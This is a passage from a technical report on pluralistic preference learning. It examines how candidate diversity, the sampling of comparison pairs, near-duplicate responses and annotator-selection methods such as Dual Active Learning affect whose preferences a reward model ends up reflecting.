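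- **Prompting** shows the model ten chosen responses as examples.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains it to imitate the chosen responses.
- **DPO** trains it on chosen and rejected pairs.
- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's better attempts at a prompt relative to its other attempts.

The table gives the smaller model's results for traditional values. Each figure is how often the judge found the steered model's answer more traditional than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

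| Method | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |

Using 21 models helped a little, and asking one model for responses that reflect diverse values helped much more. Negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered four values, two model sizes and four methods. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values. Secular-rational and self-expression values also became easier to learn, because a method needs contrasting answers to learn any preference, including a preference for the model's default values.

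The DPO results are the most useful here, because DPO shares the reward model's Bradley–Terry assumption and the DPO runs in the table used the same settings for all three datasets. The GRPO settings sometimes differed. For survival values, Zhang and colleagues penalized drift from the original model less when training on the negatively correlated data, which may explain part of that dataset's advantage. With a weak penalty, some models trained on PRISM's responses had ended up answering "no" to almost everything.

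No people took part in this test, and the same judge chose the responses and scored the results. This is a fair test of whether the candidates differ enough for a method to learn a known, consistent preference, but the gains could be smaller with real annotators' labels.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. In each comparison, a person picks the best of four responses from Llama-3.3-70B. The first set in a conversation contains three negatively correlated responses and a default one, and later sets contain four negatively correlated ones. The 3,603 annotators came from the same five countries as the survey, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which gives an annotator-aware model more data about a typical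 annotator.

The full sample is not representative. In India, 69% of annotators were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the labelling tool, and everyone had to know some English. After a second round of recruitment aimed at underrepresented groups, the researchers selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people. This subset is within five percentage points of the target shares for age, gender and ethnicity, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, where the margin is ten. The researchers could not balance it by education and did not try to balance it by politics.

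Each prompt in PRISM has only one annotator, whereas here at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how people disagree about the same set of responses. But the researchers told the model that generated these shared prompts to avoid politics, health and civil rights. Annotators could raise those subjects in their own prompts, which other people did not answer. Developers therefore can't compare different people's answers to the same prompt on many of the topics where disagreement matters most.

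In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and on the balanced English part of Community Alignment. The reward models trained on PRISM relied heavily on which language model had written a response, because they had learned whose style usually wins. This is a drawback of getting variety from many models, since a value that one model expresses more often is hard to separate from that model's style. Community Alignment avoids this problem by using a single model. However, they found that its responses differed only subtly, so the instruction to be diverse may change the responses less than the coverage figures suggest.

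### When the trained model writes the next candidates

In an adaptive system, the language model being trained often generates the next round of candidates, so early labels affect which views later annotators can choose. Halpern and colleagues warn of preference collapse, in which strong optimisation concentrates a model's output on a few high-scoring responses and amplifies majority views.

This can happen quickly. The solution to the training objective given earlier multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$. Suppose 8.5% of answers express survival values, which gives the 30% coverage in sets of four that Zhang and colleagues measured. If the reward model scores those answers one point lower than the rest and $\tau$ is 0.5, their share falls to about 1.2% and coverage falls to 5%. If the early annotators were unrepresentative, later ones will have few chances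 to correct them.

There is still a good argument for generating candidates with the updated model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that a fixed generator limits what a developer can learn, and that fresh samples from the updated model can speed up learning considerably. But the proof assumes a single, exact source of preferences, and "coverage" there means coverage of the responses that source likes best. When people disagree, candidates that help a model learn the majority's favourite quickly may leave out everyone else's. To get some of the speed and some of the variety, a developer can draw part of every candidate set from the updated model and the rest from the original model by negatively correlated sampling.

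### Check coverage before paying for labels

Generating responses costs little compared with labelling them, so a developer can measure coverage before collecting labels. With 10,000 labels, at most 1,500 choices can provide evidence of a preference for traditional answers if coverage is 15%, and at most 6,000 if it is 60%.

1. **List the positions people hold on each topic.** Opinion surveys are one source. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, built synthetic preference data from a values survey covering 92 countries. Another is to ask people in the pilot what answer they would have wanted. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark that sorts users' written opinions on each question into clusters. Whoever draws up the list decides what can count as missing, so people from the groups concerned should help to write it.

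2. **Generate trial candidate sets.** Use a random sample of prompts on each topic, with the same model and settings as in the real collection. With 200 sets, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points.

3. **Find out which positions appear.** Ask people who hold a position whether any response expresses it in a way they would accept. An AI judge can take over once the developer knows its error rates. If it detects the position in a share $s$ of the sets that contain it and in a share $f$ of those that don't, and reports coverage $o$, then true coverage is

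$$c=\frac{o-f}{s-f}.$$

   With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, reported coverage of 60% means about 57%. If $f$ is 0.4, it means only 40%.

4. **Count the sets that contain both the position and an alternative to it.** Four religious answers reveal as little about $w$ as four secular ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that rewordings of one view should not count as several, and that a system shouldn't get credit for views nobody holds.

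5. **Fill the gaps and measure again.** The developer can name the missing position in the instruction or pay someone who holds it to write a response. The new responses should match the others in length and quality, or annotators may reject them for the writing. Even then they may be at a disadvantage, since annotators tend to favour typical-sounding responses, according to evidence cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). If the model in training generates later candidates, the developer should repeat the check every round.

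Similarity scores, which software computes by turning the responses into numbers, are an unreliable substitute for the list. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported striking uniformity across language models, partly on the basis of such scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas in answer to the same prompt passed that paper's threshold for near-identical responses. Some excess uniformity remained after they allowed for this. Similarity scores can therefore make a varied set look uniform, and they can't show which position is missing from a uniform one.

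Candidate responses don't have to reflect each position's share of the population. They are more like names on a ballot than votes, so a view that 5% of people hold can appear in every relevant set and still lose to a more popular one. Proportional sampling would often leave out minority views. If four randomly chosen people each wrote a response, a view held by 10% of the population would appear in only 34% of the sets. The ballot analogy is imperfect, though, because the developer's choice of which responses to pair for comparison can change their final ranking.

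## Choose which responses are compared

Four candidate responses form six possible pairs, and the developer has to decide how often annotators see each one. If the Bradley–Terry model described people's choices exactly, this decision would affect only how quickly the reward model learned the scores. When people disagree, the choice of pairs can also change which response scores highest, even with unlimited data.

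### An example with three responses

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be three responses to the same prompt. Suppose 60% of people rank $x$ over $y$ over $z$, and 40% rank $y$ over $z$ over $x$. If everyone chooses the response they rank higher, $x$ beats $y$ 60% of the time, $x$ beats $z$ 60% of the time, and $y$ always beats $z$.

No set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. Under Bradley–Terry, $x$ would have to score 0.41 above both $y$ and $z$, which makes $y$ and $z$ equal, but $y$ would also have to score far above $z$. The fitted scores are a compromise in which pairs with more labels have more weight.

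Write $\nu_{ab}$ for the rate at which the developer samples the pair $a$, $b$, and $p_{ab}$ for the share of people who choose $a$ from it. With unlimited data, the best-fitting scores satisfy one equation for each response $a$, which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive for any sampling rates:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\nu_{ab}\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\nu_{ab}\,p_{ab}.$$

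The left side counts the wins that the model predicts for $a$, and the right side counts the wins that $a$ gets. The model therefore has to match each response's total, but not the result of each pair. If annotators see the $x$–$y$ and $x$–$z$ pairs equally often and the $y$–$z$ pair $w$ times as often as either, the equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
x:&\quad \sigma(r_x-r_y)+\sigma(r_x-r_z)=0.6+0.6\\
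y:&\quad \sigma(r_y-r_x)+w\,\sigma(r_y-r_z)=0.4+w\\
z:&\quad \sigma(r_z-r_x)+w\,\sigma(r_z-r_y)=0.4.
\end{aligned}$$

The higher reward switches between $x$ and $y$ where $r_x=r_y$. The equation for $x$ then becomes $0.5+\sigma(r_x-r_z)=1.2$, so $\sigma(r_x-r_z)=0.7$. Putting this into the equation for $y$ gives $0.5+0.7w=0.4+w$, so $w=1/3$. The equation for $z$ also holds, since $0.3+0.3/3=0.4$.

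| Rate of the $y$–$z$ pair, relative to each other pair | $x$'s score minus $y$'s | $y$'s score minus $z$'s | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times | −0.77 | 2.81 | $y$ |
| Equal | −0.31 | 1.55 | $y$ |
| One third | 0 | 0.85 | $x$ and $y$ tie |
| One tenth | 0.24 | 0.35 | $x$ |
| Never | 0.41 | 0 | $x$ |

The people and their opinions are the same in every row. When the developer samples the $y$–$z$ pair less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, the model gives the highest score to $x$, the last choice of 40% of people. In the bottom row, the model also scores $y$ and $z$ equally, although everyone prefers $y$ to $z$.

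A developer could defend either winner, since a majority prefers $x$ to each alternative and $y$ is nobody's last choice. But the sampling rates determine which one wins, and the developer may never have considered which one should.

Adaptive selection makes this more likely. People split 60–40 on two of the pairs (an entropy of 0.97 bits) and all agree on $y$ against $z$. A rule that selects pairs on which people are divided would therefore drop the $y$–$z$ pair and put $x$ first. A rule that selects the pair with the least certain prediction under the Bradley–Terry model also puts $x$ first. If all pairs start with equal numbers of labels, that pair is $x$–$y$ and it stays the least certain, so every new label goes to it. Once it has more than twice as many labels as each of the others, $x$ takes the lead. A rule that selects pairs with large differences in score would instead choose $y$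 against $z$ and extend $y$'s lead.

### What the theorems require

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution $\pi$, and that each response's score can vary freely. If the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model doesn't exactly reproduce people's combined preferences, then fitting it to pairs drawn from some other distribution over the same responses gives different score gaps, even with unlimited data.

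The condition that Bradley–Terry fits imperfectly is easy to meet. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of people with different scores, even if each person's choices follow such a model.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average rate of winning against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a reward function that can give each response any score, and a small penalty on large scores. They illustrate the danger with a college admissions chatbot. Most of its customers are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training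 teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

Halpern and colleagues give a version for any distribution $\pi$, as long as the two responses are still independent draws:

$$\text{Borda}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}\big[P(a\succ b)\big].$$

In the example, if a response paired with itself counts as half a win, the difference between the top two is

$$\text{Borda}(y)-\text{Borda}(x)=-0.1\,\pi(x)-0.1\,\pi(y)+0.4\,\pi(z)=0.5\,\pi(z)-0.1.$$

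So $y$ leads only if $z$ makes up more than 20% of the generated responses. The lead could therefore reverse when the model being trained also generates the candidates. If $y$ leads at first, training makes $z$ rarer because $z$ has the lowest score, and once $z$'s share drops below 20%, $x$ leads in new data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain from misreporting their preferences. With equal sampling, $x$ would win if more than a third of its supporters falsely claimed to prefer $z$ to $y$.

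Neither version of the Borda result covers an acquisition rule that picks the two responses together. Gölz and colleagues note that the Borda score isn't defined in that case, and they see no obvious way to extend the result. The likelihood equations still hold, so they are the safer guide to adaptive data.

Real reward models also share parameters across responses, so they can't score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

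Shirali and colleagues estimated how often sampling would affect the ranking of options on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They inferred how much different groups liked each option, then calculated Borda scores under different sampling distributions. The ranking could change on 20% of questions, and the top option on 9%. In half of the questions where the ranking could change, moving 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change it. These figures come from survey answers, so the rates for AI responses could be higher or lower.

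### Near-duplicates

Borda scores depend on how common each rival response is, so adding paraphrases of one response can change which response leads. In a pool of ten responses, where nine are versions of $x$ or $y$ and one is $z$, $z$ has a 10% share and $x$ leads. If a language model adds two paraphrases of $z$, its share rises to 25% and $y$ leads.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that the standard fit has this weakness and demonstrated it with descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. In the original dataset, descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions that focused on art did.

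To correct for near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates therefore split one weight between them. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a sufficiently close duplicate barely changes the scores under this method, and the average score for each topic in the Paris test stayed roughly the same.

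The Paris test shows that duplicates can change a result, but not how often they do in practice. The proof also assumes many comparisons between every pair of responses, but a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues raise a harder problem, which is that the protection depends on how the developer measures distance. Similarity scores often rate different ideas as nearly identical, as the evidence on candidate generation showed. If an answer that recommends prayer lies close to one that recommends meditation, the weights will treat the two views as one.

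### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the harm to users as distortion, where a distortion of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter $\beta$ for how strongly utility determines choice. If someone would pick their worst response over their best only 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

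RLHF's distortion grows no faster than $\beta^2$ when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently and the trained model is free to choose any response. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion has no upper limit when the two responses are not independent.

The proof uses a chain of responses and three groups of equal size. The first response gives every group a utility of 1/3. With each later response, the group that had the most utility drops to zero, and each of the other two gains slightly less than half of what that group lost. Because two groups gain, the new response beats the previous one more than half the time. If annotators almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted scores rise with every step while average utility falls towards zero, so RLHF selects the last response.

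Real preference data may never look like this, but an algorithm that keeps comparing the current leader with its closest challenger would also collect mostly comparisons between neighbours. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about LMArena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often. They leave open whether its adaptive sampling biases the rankings.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first to the second. In the example, it could learn the figures of 60%, 60% and 100% at any sampling rates, provided the data included enough comparisons of every pair. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, then searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's distortion stays below about 2.34 when $\beta$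 is 4.6, however the developer samples the pairs.

This removes the dependence on sampling, but it doesn't help the minority. Since a majority prefers $x$ to each alternative, the method would always choose $x$ unless a limit on drift prevented it. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common practice, also ranks $x$ first, whatever the sampling rates.

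### The limits of anonymous labels

Choosing pairs well doesn't let a developer recover people's average reward from anonymous labels. Suppose 40% of people score a blunt answer 4 points above a cautious one, and 60% score it 1.53 points below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses the blunt answer 98% of the time and the second group 18% of the time. The labels split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent, but the blunt answer's average score is 0.68 points higher.

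Shirali and colleagues proved that when there are at least two types of people, no method can reliably use such data to rank responses by average reward. They treat the average as the natural target but acknowledge that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question.

Two labels from the same person provide some of the missing information. If everyone were indifferent, a person who answered afresh each time would give the same answer twice in 50% of cases. In the mixed population above, the figure is 81%. The developer doesn't have to repeat questions to use this. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of labels from the same person and use it to estimate $V$, the variance in people's score gaps. They then correct the usual formula, with $\bar\Delta$ as the average gap and $\sigma''$ as the second derivative of $\sigma$:

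$$P(y_1\succ y_2)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

If 60% of labels favour $y_1$, the ordinary fit gives a gap of 0.41. With a variance of 2, the corrected gap is 0.74. The correction is partial because it accounts for how much people differ but not for which side feels more strongly. When labels split evenly, it still gives a gap of zero, so it can't show that the blunt answer has the higher average in the example.

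If every type of person labels every comparison, a developer can learn exactly the right policy by training the language model directly, without a reward model. But Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss function of the kind they study that converges on the right policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. An uncertainty-seeking rule devotes the most labels to those comparisons. As a practical alternative, the researchers propose fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires knowing or inferring each annotator's type.

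### How current methods pick pairs

ActiveUltraFeedback, by Melikidze and colleagues, shows what current acquisition rules select for. For each prompt, an ensemble predicts each candidate response's score, with upper and lower bounds. An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose a pair, a language model judges the pair, and the system retrains the ensemble on the new label. The researchers tested the resulting datasets by training language models on them with DPO and averaging the improvement over four benchmarks, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality.

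| Rule | Pair it selects | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two candidates | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose result is most uncertain | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | The best candidate in each of two random draws of plausible scores | 0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | The candidate with the best worst-case result, and its hardest rival | 0.016 |
| Double Reverse Thompson Sampling | The best candidate in one random draw and the worst in another | 0.127 |
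| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest plausible chance of a clear winner | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.008 as noise. By that standard, the two rules that look for large gaps in quality did far better than random selection, and the other three did worse. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the successful rules gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The savings were smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset. Melikidze and colleagues explain that Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB often compared two strong answers, from which the model learned little.

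They break the results down by benchmark, prompt collection and training method, but not by group. A breakdown by group would have shown little in this experiment, because its single AI judge never produces the conflict between $x$, $y$ and $z$. With human annotators, rules that select for large gaps would favour pairs on which people agree. Pairs on which people's values conflict would get few labels, and the reward model would have to infer the scores of those responses from other comparisons.

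### A guarantee for groups

Brodkey and colleagues report results by group and prove a guarantee for each group. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap, as women and people over 60 do. The method uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that can vary its mix of responses according to which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, each group's distortion stays within the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. The number of comparisons required grows slowly with the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is half as large.

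Their active rule draws one response from the current policy $\pi$ and the other uniformly from the remaining candidates. With $m$ candidates, the chance of selecting the pair $a$, $b$ is

$$\rho(a,b)=\frac{\pi(a)+\pi(b)}{m-1}.$$

Every pair has some chance of being selected, and the method divides by that chance when it learns from a label. Suppose the current policy produces $x$ 90% of the time, $y$ 8% and $z$ 2%, and the $y$–$z$ pair gets 5% of the labels. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would put $x$ first because so few labels compare $y$ with $z$. Dividing by the selection probability keeps the pair's low share of labels from biasing the estimate.

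In the coffee experiment described earlier, Brodkey and colleagues also compared active and random selection, using simulated choices with some noise. Distortion for the worst-off group was 1.093 with active selection and 1.105 with random pairs. Active selection did not increase that group's distortion here, but most of the improvement over older methods came from serving groups differently.

In the same experiment's main test, two methods that learned a single policy from the whole population's comparisons served the worst-off group less well than picking a coffee at random. Their distortions for the worst-off group were 1.25 and 1.28, compared with 1.12 for random choice.

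The guarantee covers only one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and it requires the developer to know which groups each user belongs to. It doesn't protect a group that nobody named, and it can't be applied to a single reward model that gives each response the same score for every user.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the developer to fix the comparison distribution before collecting labels, by deciding which alternatives each response is compared with and how often. The simplest choice is to show every pair in the candidate set equally often, although this isn't neutral, since the result still depends on which responses are in the set. An acquisition rule can still choose the prompts, because that leaves the mix of pairs within each prompt unchanged. If the model in training writes new candidates, the developer should also track how common each kind of answer becomes.

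Near-duplicate responses should be merged before pairing begins. Software can propose merges, but people who hold the views in question should check a sample of them, for the same reason they should check coverage.

Developers who want an algorithm to choose pairs can reserve a share of labels for random pairs, but a small share won't stop the algorithm's choices from distorting the ranking. Suppose the developer assigns 10% of all labels to random pairs and the algorithm divides the rest equally between the $x$–$y$ and $x$–$z$ pairs. The $y$–$z$ pair then gets 3.3% of the labels and each of the others gets 48.3%, so $x$ still comes first. The random share would have to exceed 43% for $y$ to come first.

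A 10% floor of random pairs is still worth having. It gives every pair a chance of being selected, so the developer can later weight labels by their selection probabilities. The developer can also fit one reward model to the random pairs and another to all the pairs, then compare their rankings. If the rankings differ by more than sampling error, the selection rule has changed the result.

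## Choose annotators by how informative they are

A developer who has a prompt and a pair of responses to compare can send them to whichever annotator is free, or let an algorithm pick the annotator whose answer should improve the reward estimate most. Researchers call the second approach teacher selection, because they think of annotators as teaching the reward model. This approach relies on the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow the shared reward.

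### A parameter for each annotator

An annotator with rationality parameter $\beta$ chooses response $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\mu=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$. With $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. An annotator with $\beta=0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta$ almost always picks the higher-scoring response.

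*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated 21 diners who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Before each of 100 questions, the algorithm calculated which diner's answer was likely to improve the reward estimate most, and asked that diner. This worked better than always asking the most rational diner, because mistakes are informative. If one restaurant is slightly better than another, a perfect judge always picks it, which shows which restaurant is better but not by how much. A less reliable judge sometimes picks the worse one, and the frequency of those mistakes shows how small the difference is.

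Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, added the cost of each question and let the algorithm decide when to ask as well as whom. In their main simulation, a system recommends conference papers to a student and can consult three professors who differ greatly in reliability. The system made better recommendations when it chose which professor to consult than when it consulted one at random. They also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, using COVID-19 tests in place of people. Medical tests suit the model well because they have error rates but no values of their own.

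Annotators differ in their values as well as in how informative they are, but Freedman and colleagues assume that all annotators share one utility function, and Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work.

### Dual Active Learning

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the annotator together. They describe three models of annotators, each a special case of the next:

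- **Model I** treats all annotators alike.
- **Model II** gives each annotator one value of $\beta$.
- **Model III** gives annotator $j$ a separate value, $\beta_j^{(k)}$, for each topic $k$. A lawyer can then be reliable on law and unreliable on music.

Their method uses Model III:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,j)=\sigma\big(\beta_j^{(k)}\,\theta^\top z\big),\qquad z=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2).$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes for a prompt and response, and $\theta^\top z$ is the score gap $\Delta$. All three models use the same reward parameters $\theta$ for every annotator, so annotators can differ in reliability but not in what they want.

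To decide what to ask, the method measures how precisely the labels so far determine $\theta$. The standard measure is the Fisher information, which after $t$ labels is the matrix

$$H_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\beta_s^2\,\mu_s(1-\mu_s)\,z_s z_s^\top.$$

The plausible values of $\theta$ form an ellipsoid around the estimate, and its volume shrinks as the determinant of $H_t$ grows. Statisticians call a set of questions D-optimal if it makes that determinant as large as possible. Since the best questions depend on the unknown $\theta$, the algorithm works in steps:

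1. Fit $\theta$ to a small starting set of labels.
2. For every available comparison and every annotator, calculate the determinant that one more label would give.
3. Send the comparison in the best combination to the annotator in that combination.
4. Refit $\theta$ and repeat until the budget runs out.

Step 2 is easier than it sounds, because a new label multiplies the determinant by

$$1+\beta^2\mu(1-\mu)\;z^\top H_{t-1}^{-1}z.$$

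The term $z^\top H_{t-1}^{-1}z$ is large when earlier labels provide little information about that kind of comparison, and it does not depend on who answers. For a given comparison, the choice of annotator therefore depends only on $\beta^2\mu(1-\mu)$. Two people with the same $\beta$ are interchangeable, even if one has answered a thousand questions and the other none, and hearing from a new group has no value in itself.

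Liu and colleagues proved that the method approaches the D-optimal design when $\beta$ is known and there are enough labels. In a simulation with 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, its error in estimating $\theta$ was 1.25, compared with 3.30 for random selection. The error was 1.48 when only the comparisons were chosen and 2.16 when only the annotators were, so most of the gain came from choosing the comparisons. The simulated annotators all shared one reward, matching the model's assumption.

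### What one label is worth

The table shows the information in a single label when the score gap is 1.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring response | $\beta^2\mu(1-\mu)$ | Relative to $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.166 | 0.85 |

About 20 labels from an annotator with $\beta=0.2$ provide as much information as one label from an annotator with $\beta=1$. Information peaks when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4 and then falls, because a nearly perfect judge's labels reveal little about the size of the gap between the scores. When two responses have almost equal scores, however, the most reliable annotator is the most informative.

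Liu and colleagues conclude from this result that developers shouldn't ask only lawyers about law. In their model, a non-lawyer is useful only because they make mistakes at an informative rate, so the result isn't an argument for including different points of view.

### What happens to people who disagree

Suppose an annotator's values are the exact opposite of the shared reward. When two responses' scores differ by 1, this annotator picks the higher-scoring one 27% of the time, while an annotator who shares the reward picks it 73% of the time. A $\beta$ of −1 would describe the first annotator perfectly, but the model requires $\beta\geq0$, so the best fit is zero.

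At $\beta=0$ the information in a label is zero for every comparison. The algorithm will never ask this person again as long as anyone else has a positive $\beta$. The person's earlier labels stop counting too. If $y$ is 1 when an annotator chooses $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, each label pulls on $\theta$ by

$$\beta\,(y-\mu)\,z,$$

which is also zero.

Allowing negative values of $\beta$ wouldn't make the learned reward reflect the dissenter's preferences. Since $\beta^2\mu(1-\mu)$ is the same for $\beta = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, the algorithm would query this person as often as someone who shares the reward. But it would invert the answers, so each time the dissenter chose the cautious response, the blunt one's score would rise.

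Who counts as a dissenter depends on who supplied most of the labels. In the example from the start of the report, group A gave 500 labels and mostly chose the blunt answer, while group B gave 100 and mostly chose the cautious one. A pooled model learned a reward gap of 0.85. If the developer fits a $\beta$ for each group along with the reward, the likelihood is highest when group B's $\beta$ is zero and the gap is 1.39, the same as if group B's labels had been left out. If group B had supplied the 500 labels and group A the 100, the fit would have treated group A as irrational instead.

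Most real dissenters disagree on some topics and not others. Suppose an annotator opposes the shared reward on one topic, which makes up a fifth of their questions, and every score gap is 1. Under Model II, their $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.57, and each label is treated as 38% as informative as before. Under Model III, their $\beta$ falls to zero on that topic and stays at 1 on the others, so the developer would keep consulting them about everything except the topic on which they disagree.

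Annotators can also be excluded by chance. With a gap of 1, about one in eight annotators whose true $\beta$ is 1 will pick the lower-scoring response in at least three of their first five comparisons, which gives a fitted $\beta$ of zero. After 20 comparisons, about 2% will still have a fitted $\beta$ of zero. Liu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ first and then hold it fixed, so later labels can't correct it. They suggest updating it during collection as future work. They found that the method remained stable when $\beta$ contained errors, but they only tested overestimated $\beta$ values, so the test never included an annotator whose $\beta$ was wrongly set to zero.

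A person who clicks at random also gets a $\beta$ of about zero. So does someone with firm values unrelated to the shared reward, such as a person who always chooses the answer that mentions family. The model can't distinguish between these annotators, because $\beta$ measures only how well their choices match the shared scores.

### The case for asking some people less

Some annotators are careless, and a pooled model gives their labels full weight. Suppose careful annotators choose one response 90% of the time, and 30% of the labels come from people clicking at random. The response then wins 78% of the time, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27. This makes the reward model worse for everyone, including minorities.

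On questions of fact, even consistent disagreement may be error. With a separate $\beta$ for each topic, a nurse can be assigned medical questions without having to know contract law. Choosing annotators this way suits labels that are Evidence about facts in Coyne's sense. It can also work under Extension, provided that $\beta$ measures agreement with the designers rather than with whoever gave the most labels.

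The defence fails for Evidence about community views and under Authority, because in both cases unusual answers are part of what the developer is trying to learn.

### The PRISM experiment

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 42,306 comparisons built from the first turns of PRISM's conversations, treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one. They sorted the participants into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and fitted a $\beta$ for each combination. They held back a fifth of the comparisons for testing and used each method to select 5,000 labels, in batches of 50 or 100. They repeated this 20 times with different splits.

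Dual Active Learning predicted held-out choices more accurately than the alternatives. On one set of easy chat comparisons from the original RewardBench, it scored 90.6% with batches of 50, compared with 79.0% for random selection. The gain was smaller on Python code, where it scored 58.0% and random selection scored 53.4%.

They also used each reward model to pick the best of the two to four responses to a PRISM question, then looked up how highly people had rated the pick:

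| Method | Mean human rating, batches of 50 | Mean human rating, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Active Learning | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Choosing only annotators | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Choosing only comparisons | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The gain over random selection is small, at 1.0 and 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. Choosing the comparisons but not the annotators did worse than random selection, although it had produced most of the gain in the simulation.

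Liu and colleagues don't report the fitted values of $\beta$, how many of the 5,000 labels came from each group, or how accurate the reward model was for each group. One or more of the 14 groups could have received no questions on some topics, and readers couldn't tell from the published results. Higher average ratings don't rule this out, since an average can rise even when a small group's ratings fall.

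It is also unclear how freely the algorithm could choose annotators. Only one participant rated each PRISM conversation, and Liu and colleagues don't explain where a label came from if the algorithm assigned the conversation to a group other than that participant's.

The way they set the scale of $\beta$ adds another assumption. Doubling every $\beta$ and halving $\theta$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so they had to fix the scale. They did this by setting $\beta$ to 1 in the first topic for all 14 groups, which assumes that every group follows the shared reward equally well on that topic. Setting it for just one group would have fixed the scale without this assumption.

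Publishing the 14-by-22 table of $\beta$ values would help settle what the parameter measures in practice. If a group's $\beta$ were near zero on one topic, such as religion, and near 1 on the rest, different values would be a likelier explanation than carelessness. An individual may be careless, but a whole group is unlikely to be careless about only one topic.

In a further test, Liu and colleagues used three language models as annotators on two other datasets. They fitted a reward to the datasets' existing labels, then estimated each model's $\beta$ from how well its choices matched that reward. An annotator therefore counted as "rational" if it agreed with the original labels.

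### Quality filters

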